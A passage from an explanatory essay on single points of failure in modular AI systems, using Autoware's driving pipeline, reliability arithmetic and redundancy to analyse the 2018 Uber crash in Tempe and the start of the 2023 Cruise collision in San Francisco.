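# Single points of failure in AI systems built from sub-tasks

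## Dividing a task among learned modules, and how one can fail the whole

Many AI systems split a complex task into narrow sub-tasks and give each one to a module, a part of the system that does little else. Most modules contain a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than hand-written rules. A pipeline is a chain of modules in which each takes the output of earlier ones as its input. The earlier modules are upstream, the later ones are downstream, and the interface between two modules is whatever one passes to the other. Driverless cars commonly work this way, as do many systems that link several language models. A downstream module usually gets its information about the world only from the modules before it. If one of them is wrong and nothing later catches the error, the whole system can fail even though every other module worked as designed.

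### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car might be travelling along a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. Companies that run driverless cars mostly keep their software private, but Autoware's developers publish what each module in their open-source driving system receives and sends. Autoware's layout is common. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) found that typical pipelines start with localisation and object detection, go on to prediction and decision making, and end with motor commands.

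The sensors record the pedestrian as a patch of pixels in a camera image and a scatter of points from the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A radar may also detect an object at some range. Localisation works out the car's position, heading and speed. In Autoware, perception, planning and control all need this information, so an error in the car's position can reach most of the system at once.

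Detection takes the images and the lidar points and returns a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a class. The detectors in Autoware's *Perception component design* can assign one of twelve classes, including pedestrian, bicycle, car, animal, hazard and "unknown". Several detectors can run in parallel, and another module merges their lists.

Tracking links the lists from successive moments. It gives the pedestrian an identity number, so that she counts as the same person from one frame to the next, and estimates her velocity. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections. For each stream, an engineer sets whether the tracker should rely on its sizes, classes and orientations, and whether its detections can start a new track. A pedestrian who appears only in a stream that can't start new tracks is never tracked.

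Prediction combines the tracked objects with the map and returns paths that each object might follow, with a probability for each. Our pedestrian might keep crossing the road or step back. Autoware's *Perception* describes the message that then goes to planning. For each object, the message contains the probability that it exists, its possible classes with their probabilities, its position, velocity, acceleration and shape, and its predicted paths.

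Planning turns all this into a trajectory, the course and speed that the car should follow over the next few seconds. In Autoware, one part of planning chooses the route, others handle behaviour such as lane changes and intersections, and a validation step checks the result. If every earlier step has gone well, the trajectory brings the car to a stop before it reaches the pedestrian. Control takes this trajectory and the car's current motion and, in Autoware, outputs a target steering angle, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). That command contains no information about the pedestrian, and control will follow a trajectory that leads into her as accurately as one that stops in front of her.

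### Pigeonholing

Neil Lawrence (2019), in *Data Science and Digital Systems*, calls this way of dividing a task pigeonholing. His two tests for a sub-task are whether designers can refine the decision into repetitive tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, and whether they can represent each of those tasks as a mathematical mapping, a function from numbers to numbers.

The task "find the pedestrians in this image" passes both tests, because the input is a grid of pixel values, the output is a list of boxes and labels, and people can mark up thousands of images with the right answers. Nobody can list everything that bears on "drive considerately past a school" or write down the one correct output, so it fails both tests. Designers can only replace it with tasks that pass, such as finding the pedestrians, predicting where they will walk, and keeping a set distance from them. No module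 may then be responsible for some of what "considerately" meant. Lawrence warns of a related mistake, worrying about the type of model while neglecting whether the decomposition suits the task.

Lawrence divides tasks because machine learning models are limited by both their form and their data. A model is a relatively simple function, usually a smooth one, and outside a few famous exceptions such as speech and images it takes its input as a list of numbers. It is also only as good as its data. Many of the repetitive tasks people perform are too complex for any single algorithm of this kind, so somebody has to choose which piece to automate. In the notes for a talk at Cambridge that November, *Machine Learning Systems Design* (Lawrence, 2019), he wrote that today's systems "only work well when their tasks are pigeonholed". The environment has to be narrow as well. In an earlier talk, *Narrowing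 the Intelligence Gap* (Lawrence, 2019), he could imagine a driverless car on a highway, but found it harder to imagine one in the city centres of Naples, Kampala or Delhi.

Since 2019, single networks have become able to handle text, images and sound together. End-to-end training, in which the whole chain from input to final action learns together, has become a serious alternative to separate modules in driving. Pigeonholing has still survived in systems such as Autoware. In Autoware's *Planning*, a rule-based planner is the default, and the learned planner that can replace it gets its objects from separate detection and tracking modules. The plan for version 2.0, in Autoware's *Architecture design*, adds generator modules that propose trajectories and a selector module that checks them and picks one. The selector does not yet run in release 2.0.0.

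Lawrence also pointed out that modules placed together tend to "co-evolve", and that downstream corrections can compensate for upstream errors. Suppose a detector always places pedestrians 20 centimetres too close. A prediction module trained on its output will learn to correct the error, and the pair will work well. If a team then fixes the detector, the prediction module will still apply its correction, and every prediction will be 20 centimetres out. Lawrence's own example in *Machine Learning Systems Design* is a car whose detection of cyclists depends on its detection of the road surface. An objectively better road-surface module can still harm the detection of cyclists, because the cyclist module has become sensitive to the quirks of the old version and needs retraining. Improving one module can therefore make the whole system fail, and testing that module alone would not reveal the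 problem.

### What engineers gain from the division

Despite these side effects, there are strong reasons to use modules. Each team can work separately on one component with defined inputs and outputs, and nobody has to understand the whole system. Yurtsever and colleagues count it a major advantage that engineers can apply the existing literature in computer vision, robotics and vehicle dynamics directly to a module. They add that a designer can put a hard-coded emergency rule on top of a sophisticated planner without changing the planner itself.

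Separate modules are also easier to test. A team can run a pedestrian detector on a million labelled images without a car, and can test a planner on invented scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) observe in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the modular approach persists in autonomous driving partly because individual components are easier to validate and unit-test.

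Each module may also need less data than a single network trained on the whole task. Suppose pedestrians come in 100 kinds of appearance and streets in 100 kinds of layout. A detector that learns the appearances and a planner that learns the layouts cover 200 cases between them, whereas a single network that had to see every appearance in every layout would face 10,000. Real networks generalise, so the gap is smaller, but it explains why a team with limited data would rather divide the task.

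Dividing a system into modules also gives engineers intermediate results they can read. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute described dividing the problem into blocks "where we understand what each block does". After a near miss with a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian appears in the list of objects. If not, the fault lies in detection or tracking. If the pedestrian is listed with a sensible predicted path, the fault lies in a later module. Lawrence expects end-to-end training to improve performance but lose this advantage, since a system that people cannot interpret is harder to diagnose and adapt.

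Software engineers call dividing a system into modules "separation of concerns". Lawrence's *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design* concludes that no team is then concerned with the system as a whole. The division can also waste work. Autoware's *Planning component design* acknowledges that perception may process objects that planning does not need, because the two are separate.

### The arithmetic of a chain

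A single point of failure is a part whose error makes the whole system fail even when every other part works as designed. Whether a module is one depends on the rest of the system and on the situation. A camera-based detector that misses a pedestrian is a single point of failure if nothing else can stop the car, but not if a separate radar can trigger the brakes. Lawrence's example of an ordinary engineered object is a water pump, which has only one route through it because designers want to use as few components as the job requires. They add redundancy, a second means of doing the same thing, only in safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls.

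The standard example in driving is a crash in Florida in May 2016. A Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry's trailer, and its driver died. According to both McAllister and colleagues and Yurtsever and colleagues, the perception module mistook the white trailer for bright sky, and the mistake passed down to motion planning. This is a simple case of error propagation, because a planner that receives clear sky as input plans to drive on. The human driver, whose job was to supervise the system, was a second means of avoiding the collision, but he did not brake either.

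The effect of length on a chain is easy to calculate. Let r₁ be the probability that the first module is right, r₂ the same for the second, and so on up to rₙ. If every module must be right for the system to succeed, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the whole is the product:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Five modules that each work 99% of the time make a system that works 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of the time. With twenty modules, the figure drops to 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the system fails nearly once in five tries. For twenty modules to reach 99% together, each would have to reach about 99.95%. Because every factor is at most 1, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If four modules never fail and a fifth works 90% of the time, the system works 90% of the time.

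Real systems do better than this where they have some form of recovery, a later module or check that notices an error or compensates for it. Say a stage errs with probability e and something catches the error with probability c. The stage then causes a failure only when it errs and the error also escapes, which happens with probability e(1 − c), so it succeeds with probability

1 − e(1 − c)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the formula gives 0.999 for one stage and about 0.98 for twenty. Catching nine in ten errors improves reliability as much as cutting every module's error rate tenfold, and is often much easier. But the formula leaves out false alarms, and a check that triggers hard braking for no reason creates problems of its own.

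Autoware has a recovery step of this kind. Its interpolator uses tracking results to keep objects that a detector briefly misses, so one bad frame does not make the system lose a pedestrian it is already tracking. The interpolator cannot recover a pedestrian the detector has missed from the start, because there is no track to continue.

Recovery also depends on what information the interface carries. McAllister and colleagues imagine a car approaching an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception module detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the interface carries only a hard label, the prediction module has no information suggesting a turn, and the cars collide. If it carries probabilities, the prediction module can still account for a possible turn, and the decision module can slow the car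 down. This is a thought experiment, and it works only if the probabilities reflect the model's actual uncertainty, which McAllister and colleagues acknowledge existing methods can understate. Autoware's object message now has room for such probabilities, but they don't help a planner that uses only the most likely class.

Both formulas assume that errors are independent and that every uncaught error is fatal. Driving breaks both assumptions.

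A detector that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame will probably miss them in the next, because the two frames show almost the same scene. A dark coat against a dark wall is just as hard to make out a tenth of a second later. If errors were independent between frames, a detector that missed 1% of pedestrians per frame would miss the same one ten times running with a probability of 0.01¹⁰, which is practically never. Because they are not, accuracy per frame is a poor measure of the risk from a long miss. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 of the 40 metres during a two-second miss.

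Errors are also correlated across modules, which can make the chain more reliable. If all five modules in the 99% chain failed on exactly the same occasions, say in heavy rain, the chain would work 99% of the time, rather than the 95.1% given by multiplying their success rates. If no two ever failed on the same occasion, it would work 95% of the time, so for a short chain the product is close to the worst case.

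Most errors on the road are not fatal to the whole system. A detector may label a van as a truck, or miss someone walking away on the far pavement, without changing what the car should do, so counting errors exaggerates the danger. But a system can also fail when every module passes its own test, because small inaccuracies add up. A pedestrian's estimated position may be off by 30 centimetres and her velocity by half a metre per second, both within tolerance, yet her predicted position three seconds later can be off by 1.8 metres. McAllister and colleagues make the general point that errors can accumulate across individually acceptable components, with disastrous results. The product formula is therefore a poor way to predict how often a car will crash, though it is a good guide to how length and checking affect a chain's reliability.

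### A second path, and the common cause

The usual remedy for a single point of failure is to put another part beside it. If either of two parallel parts is enough, the pair fails only when both fail, and with independent errors its reliability is

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

If two parts do the same job, each works 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one will work 99.99% of the time. An article on safety assurance from the University of York describes a driving system in which radar and cameras work in parallel, using both learned and conventional algorithms. Autoware's software does something similar. Alongside the modules that name objects, it runs a simpler one called obstacle segmentation, which picks out the lidar points that come from things the car must avoid, without labelling them. If the detectors fail to recognise a pedestrian, the planner can still receive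 the pedestrian as a clump of points in the road.

However, a module must combine the two paths, and that module is again a single point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, the system cannot do better than 99.9%, even if the formula gives a higher figure for the pair.

A more serious problem is common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail together for the same reason. If each of our two parts fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that hits both, the shared cause makes both fail with probability 0.001. Independent failures add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The pair then fails about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once under the formula for independent parts. A third part of the same kind barely helps, because it removes nearly all of the 0.00008 but none of the 0.001. Voting among several copies of a model has the same limitation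 when the copies share a mistake.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the parts. Autoware's lidar detectors and its obstacle segmentation use the same point cloud, so dirt on the lidar can degrade both. Two detectors from different teams may have been trained on the same images, so both may miss the kinds of pedestrian those images lack. Fog affects both cameras and lidars. The York article therefore makes redundancy conditional on a deep understanding of each sensing path's limitations.

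### Broken parts and inadequate parts

Some of these failures happen because a part breaks, and others because a part works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard for each. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as when a wire comes loose, a memory chip flips a bit, or a bug makes the software depart from its specification. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. These hazards come from a function whose specification or performance is insufficient for some road conditions, or from foreseeable misuse.

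A learned detector that misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume falls under ISO 21448, because the camera works and the code runs as written, but the training examples did not prepare the model for the costume. Lawrence uses the word "peppercorn" for a related problem, a design failure that is not a bug because the system conforms to its specification but causes trouble anyway. In his harmless example, his nine-year-old asked the voice assistant Siri for a trillion to the power of a thousand, minus one, and it spent half an hour reading out nines. On the road, designers would have to foresee every such corner case, which is difficult because, as Lawrence puts it, "almost everything is a corner" in an uncontrolled environment.

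The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A spare computer of the same make can take over from one that has burnt out, but a second copy of the same detector would also miss the pedestrian in costume because it has the same gap. The remedy there is to add a path that works on a different principle or to restrict the roads on which the car may drive. A search for broken parts will not find such a gap. After the Florida crash, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined the Tesla's automatic braking and Autopilot, and closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a safety defect. It noted that automatic braking systems of that generation were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to cope reliably with a vehicle crossing the road ahead.

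## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: a changing label erased the pedestrian's motion

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators worked from data the car had recorded.

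The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system kept tracking an object at her position until the car hit her. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

### The last six seconds

Uber's system had the usual layout of a driving pipeline, with lidar, radar and cameras as its main sensors. It labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. From the recorded data, NTSB reconstructed how the label and the prediction changed:

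| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
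| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the system did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's path, so the planner did not react to her. The car began to slow slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

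The woman was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact. The system treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked, and the system recognised an emergency. It then held back its braking for one second, as its designers intended. After that second, 0.2 seconds before the impact, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

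### How a new label erased her movement

The system predicted an object's path by combining its goal with its tracking history. The goal was a guess about where the object was headed, based on its label and position. For example, the system assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history was the series of positions where the system had already detected the object.

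According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, when an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path from the new label's goal alone. If the new label was "other", there was no goal either, so the system assumed the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

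Each time the system changed the woman's label, it started tracking her motion from scratch. Radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object with no history and no velocity. When it labeled her a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact, it again had no history to use. After that label had lasted 0.3 seconds, the system predicted that the supposed vehicle would drive along its lane, but then the label changed again.

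The system could have predicted her path much better from her earlier positions. The NTSB places her about 3 metres from the central reservation at the first detection, and its lane widths imply that the middle of the car's lane was about 12 metres from the reservation. She therefore covered roughly 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.6 metres per second. A program that assumed she would keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, would have placed her in front of the car at about the moment it arrived.

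The error spread through an interface that discarded useful information. McAllister and colleagues' imagined car crashed at an intersection because the interface carried a hard label with no probabilities. In Tempe, the system was uncertain about the label, and when it changed the label it also erased the record of the object's movement, although that record did not depend on the label being right. NTSB does not say why Uber designed the system to erase it. A designer might have worried that a changed label meant the tracker had jumped from one object to another, making the old positions misleading.

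The system probably had another problem besides losing the history. When the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the system again had no history and predicted that she would stay still. From 2.5 seconds it used her tracking history, and the label held for another second, long enough for her to walk about 1.6 metres sideways. Yet the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal that came with the label seems to have outweighed her movement. The relative weight of goal and history is uncertain, though, because NTSB warns that path prediction depended on many factors that are not in its table.

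Even a correct label would have helped only if it stayed stable. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their observed velocity to predict a crossing, but only while it continuously detected them and labelled them as pedestrians. Yet Uber had reason to expect people to cross between junctions. Operators told the NTSB that they met such people while testing, Uber's training course prepared operators for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

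### Why 2.5 seconds was enough and 1.2 was not

Uber limited its system's deceleration to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. Braking therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength.

At 44.6 mph, the car was moving at 19.9 metres per second. While its braking built up, it would have travelled

19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.6 metres

and slowed to

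19.9 − (5 × 1.4²) ÷ 2 = 15.0 metres per second.

With the brakes then at their limit, it would have needed another

15.0² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 metres

to stop. The total is about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. (The stop itself takes longer, about 3.5 seconds, because the car slows down on the way.) A correct prediction therefore had to come at least 2.1 seconds before the impact.

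At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 47 metres away. If the system had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly then and braked at once, the car would have stopped with about 5 metres to spare. A delay of a quarter of a second would have used up that margin. At 1.2 seconds, the car was only about 22 metres away and would have reached her before the brakes built up to their limit. Immediate braking under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

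The car was physically able to brake harder than this. Police tests at the site measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g. If the car had begun braking at that rate 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just less than the distance available. Real brakes take a moment to respond, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have been enough for the car to hit her. Even then, it would have been moving slowly when it reached her. Uber's limits on braking were therefore part of the reason that 1.2 seconds was "too late".

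The woman was also moving, so braking might have prevented the collision even without enough distance for the car to stop. The slower car would have arrived later, when she might already have walked out of its path.

### The second of suppressed braking

Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". The system applied it whenever avoiding a collision would require more deceleration or jerk than the limits allowed. During the wait, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take control. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently.

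If the hazard remained after the wait, the system checked whether it could now avoid the collision by braking within its limits. If it could, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but did not use its full permitted braking to make the impact less severe. The wait began only when the required braking already exceeded the limits, and after another second the car would normally be much closer. Braking within the limits could then avoid a collision only if something had changed, such as the person moving away.

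In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 of its remaining 22 metres during the one-second wait. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system alerted her only at the end of it, with 0.2 seconds left before impact. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system that makes mistakes. It objected to combining suppression with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften the impact, because the two together removed protection once a crash had become unavoidable.

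### The backups that were missing

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. These were real engineering problems, but switching off Volvo's system removed a second path from sensors to brakes, one that did not depend on Uber's labels.

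Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. In the simulations, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact and the automatic brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

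The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. They also came from the company that made the braking system. According to NTSB, the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when the brakes would have come on, and could slow the car by at most 28 mph. The three slow impacts may therefore be optimistic, because slowing from 43 mph to less than 10 mph is a reduction of more than 33 mph.

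Other tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a similar Volvo travelling at up to 37 mph could avoid an adult crossing its path.

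The simulated Volvo system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Late recognition therefore explains only part of the outcome. Unlike the Volvo system, which could act on a late recognition, Uber's system waited one second and then did not brake hard.

That left the operator as the only backup. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash. The car was coming out of a bend when radar first detected her, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds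 before the impact.

The pedestrian was easier to see than the car's video suggests. She becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found much better visibility. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the site saw a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres away. The officer knew that somebody would be there, so the test doesn't show how soon an unprepared driver would have reacted.

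Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to a single operator. This let Uber put more cars on the road, but it also removed someone who might have noticed the woman, or noticed that the operator was watching a programme. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

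People are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails, according to research cited by the NTSB, which calls the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency". The operator in Tempe had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Simple calculations of recovery leave this effect out, because they treat a module's error rate and the chance of catching an error as independent. As an invented example, suppose engineers reduce serious errors from 1 in 100 trips to 1 in 1,000, and the operator becomes less attentive, so her chance of catching each error falls from 90% to 50%. Uncaught errors would only halve, from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 2,000, even though the software makes a tenth as many serious errors.

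### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, its system kept an object's earlier positions even when the label changed, and used them together with the label to predict the object's path. It could also predict that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber removed action suppression and allowed the system to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the deceleration limit stayed at 7 m/s², the higher jerk limit alone would let a car travelling at 44.6 mph stop in about 32 metres instead of 42. In Tempe, the new rules would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph, even if the system had recognised the emergency no earlier.

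Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking now stayed on as well. Within nine months, the two companies had solved the incompatibilities that had led Uber to disable Volvo's system. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the companies set rules for which braking command took priority. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

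At the investigators' request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian when the car was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross, began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided her.

This is limited evidence for any one repair. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The new version also included changes beyond those to prediction and braking, and it labeled the pedestrian correctly, which the old version never did, so the test can't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough with the old, unstable labels. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at 25 mph or less,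 compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

### Whether one module caused the crash

The woman's label was wrong for the whole 5.6 seconds. Every later step relied on that label, and no later module corrected it in time, so the changing label was a single point of failure within Uber's software.

The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB included the software's limitations in its findings but not in its statement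 of probable cause.

The two accounts differ because one explains why the car didn't brake and the other explains why nobody prevented the crash. The first covers the labels, the prediction rules and the suppression, while the second also has to include the operator and the company that relied on her. A stable and correct label might have saved the woman, as might a prediction based on her movement, Volvo's braking, or an operator watching the road. The changing label could lead to the crash only because Uber had disabled Volvo's braking and the operator, who was the other backup, was looking at a phone.

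Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued against looking for a single broken part. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she calls for accident models that go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors, including social and organisational ones. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from "component interaction accidents", in which every component may meet its requirements but the overall design is unsafe.

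Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent to Mars. Its landing legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded, as expected. The software treated these signals as evidence of touchdown and shut down the engines before the spacecraft reached the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the error was in how they interacted.

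For Leveson, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function. She defines safety as the absence of unacceptable losses, so a system can be reliable without being safe. She points out that we don't say the brakes failed when a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front.

Much of the Tempe crash fits this argument. The prediction software discarded the tracking history and treated unknown objects as stationary, as it was designed to do, and action suppression lasted its intended one second. Each choice also had some justification if another safeguard worked. Suppressing false alarms is less dangerous when an alert operator can brake, and disabling Volvo's system is less dangerous when Uber's own system brakes just as well. Uber combined these choices without ensuring that the assumptions behind them held.

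The perception module fits Leveson's view less well. Part of its intended function was to recognise pedestrians, and it never recognised this one. By her definition, that looks like a component failure. A defender of her view could reply that nobody specifies a learned classifier to be right every time. If the requirement is to label 99% of pedestrians correctly, one mislabelled pedestrian is within specification. But this reply makes the distinction depend on how engineers wrote the requirement. With a loose enough requirement, a learned model could make almost any mistake and still count as working as specified.

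The NTSB explains the wrong label in two different ways. In one passage, it says the system failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not consider. Elsewhere, it says the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing there, and it blames the wrong label on the difficulty of identifying objects. The error was mainly one of design if the location itself prevented the correct label, but closer to an ordinary failure of one module if the classifier couldn't recognise a person with a bicycle at night.

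The operator is also a component in Leveson's sense, and she broke Uber's rules by watching television at the wheel. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that many accidents blamed on operators would be better described as the result of flaws in the environment in which they worked. Uber gave one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and rarely checked whether she was doing it. Her lapse was therefore foreseeable, but she still failed to do her job. The Tempe crash supports Leveson's claim that interactions can turn limited errors into a fatal accident, but it is not a pure example of an accident in which every part worked as specified.

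The case also conflicts with her view of remedies, because the best-supported remedy in Tempe is a redundant one. Volvo's braking system was already installed in the car, and both the simulations and the closed-course test suggest that leaving it on would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, partly because extra parts add complexity. They prefer to remove hazards from the design. Other parts of the case fit their approach better. Keeping the tracking history when a label changes removes a dangerous interaction without adding another sensor or braking system, and the interference between the two sets of radars is the kind of complication they warn about.

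## The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2023: a misread impact triggered the wrong manoeuvre

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian near the corner of Market Street and 5th Street in San Francisco. A car with a human driver had struck the woman moments earlier and thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Almost at once it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered severe injuries.

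Most of what is publicly known about the car's behaviour comes from work that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and the public version is heavily redacted. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024), Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) of Carnegie Mellon University merged the timelines from these documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

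### Before the first impact

The taxi's lidar detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The software labelled her correctly and tracked her as she crossed one street and waited at the corner. When the light turned green, the taxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left both drove into the intersection. She stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. She crossed the taxi's lane in 2.6 seconds and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

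The software predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the taxi's lane before it arrived, so the taxi kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to take care and slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

About 4.8 seconds before the taxi's impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But the planner compared those paths only with the taxi's own and, according to Exponent, did not account for a possible collision between the other two. Pigeonholing can leave this kind of gap. The software had predicted both movements, but checking them against each other was not part of the planner's task.

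The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in the taxi's lane about two seconds later. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the taxi's tracking of her had become intermittent. The software last labelled her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi began to brake and steer with 0.25 seconds left, because it had detected something in the road ahead. This was a form of recovery, since the car could react to an obstacle without identifying it, but it came too late, and the taxi had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

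### Whether the taxi or a driver could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, 6.55 metres from the point of contact, so the taxi would have had to react immediately, but it took about half a second.

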